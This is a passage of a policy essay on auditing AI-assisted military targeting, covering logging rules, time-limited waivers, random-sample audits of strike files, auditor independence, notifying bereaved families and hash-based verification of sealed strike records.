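The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that scores people for loans, the Act requires automatic logs and human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. The refusal of a loan could therefore be better documented than targeting software's identification of a man as a fighter. The exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, but a member state could still apply the same logging rules to its own army.

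### Secrecy and the burden in combat

Governments already let independent people inspect work as sensitive as targeting, though secrecy is the usual objection to outside audits. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers and reports publicly every year. A similar body could read targeting files in secure rooms and publish how many it had read and how often the evidence was too old, without naming a source or a target. Auditors would need to be chosen carefully, because a target file may reveal an informant, the quality of a satellite's images or a weakness that an enemy could use to deceive the software.

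Commanders may object that documentation will slow them down when their own troops are in danger. The HALO Act partly addresses this concern by exempting some defences against incoming missiles and drones, where there is no time to authorise each interception and the interception is unlikely to kill anyone. For planned strikes, documenting the decision takes little time compared with reviewing the target.

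The rule that the Pentagon must stop using non-compliant systems is a greater burden. If an army discovered during a war that its main targeting platform fails to log which warnings users have seen, shutting the platform down might force staff back to an older method that misidentifies more buildings. A temporary waiver would be reasonable if a named official signed it, Congress received notice, and it expired after, say, 90 days. Without an expiry date, it could easily become permanent. A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed contains a comparable exemption for certain supervised weapons that the defence secretary considers safer than the alternatives, as long as Congress does not object.

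The number of strikes also affects what auditors can do. Just Security cites an Airwars finding that American and Israeli forces attacked 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day. None of the bills would limit the pace of attacks. At half an hour per file, one auditor would need 8,500 hours, or more than four years of work, to read all 17,000.

Auditing a random sample would be much quicker. If 1 per cent of the 17,000 strikes, or 170, had no valid approval, an auditor who read 400 randomly chosen files would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The work would take 200 hours, and the army would have to reveal less than 3 per cent of its files. But the sample would probably miss any particular mistaken strike, so an army should also investigate every credible report of civilian deaths.

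### Who should audit

Under the HALO Act, the auditors would be Pentagon staff. They would have the clearance and technical knowledge to understand a targeting file, but their careers might depend on the commanders they were auditing. The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent, as the critical report on the civilian harm plan showed. However, the president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

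The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so it is more independent of the Pentagon. Yet its 2020 warning about the target database did not prevent the Minab strike. An auditor therefore needs a way to make people act on its findings. Congress could require a named official to answer each finding by a fixed date, and suspend use of the affected data if no answer came. A commander who used the data after that could not claim to be unaware of the problem.

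According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills covers the response when AI contributes to civilian harm, such as an investigation after a strike. The HALO Act comes closest. It would require the Pentagon to give Congress a detailed account of serious incidents, including civilian deaths, every six months, which would be hard to do without some kind of inquiry. But the Pentagon would decide what counted as a significant use of AI and would report on its own conduct. It would be safer to require an independent review whenever there is credible evidence that a strike involving AI killed civilians.

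This arrangement leaves out families, because the reports would go to committees of Congress. Under British surveillance law, if the commissioner finds a serious error that caused someone significant harm, he must tell that person when this is in the public interest. An army could have a similar duty to tell bereaved families that it carried out the strike, what it believed the target was, and whether it has since found that belief to be wrong. Little of this information would usually endanger a source. An army may have no safe way to contact families in enemy territory, but it could pass the information through a neutral intermediary. Fear of lawsuits is a weak objection for the United States, because its courts would dismiss most such claims.

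None of these domestic bodies would satisfy an enemy state, or a family that distrusts the institutions of the country that bombed it. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to verify human control under a treaty on autonomous weapons. Each state would keep sealed records of its attacks and deposit a hash of each record with an international body. Inspectors could then ask for the record of a suspicious attack and check it against its hash, while the state kept its other records secret.

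The same method could work for decision support, with the targeting file and the approval in the sealed record. It would have the same limits as any hashed log, though inspectors could use satellite images of bomb damage to look for attacks that the state never recorded.

States that carry out many strikes have little reason to accept such inspections, and the United States did not consent to an international inquiry even after Kunduz. Governments that export targeting software may have more influence, because they can set conditions before a buyer receives it. According to Just Security, the rules on transferring military AI are still largely unclear. An exporting government could require the buyer to keep specified records and open them to an agreed inspector after a credible report of civilian deaths. It could stop updating the software if the buyer refused.
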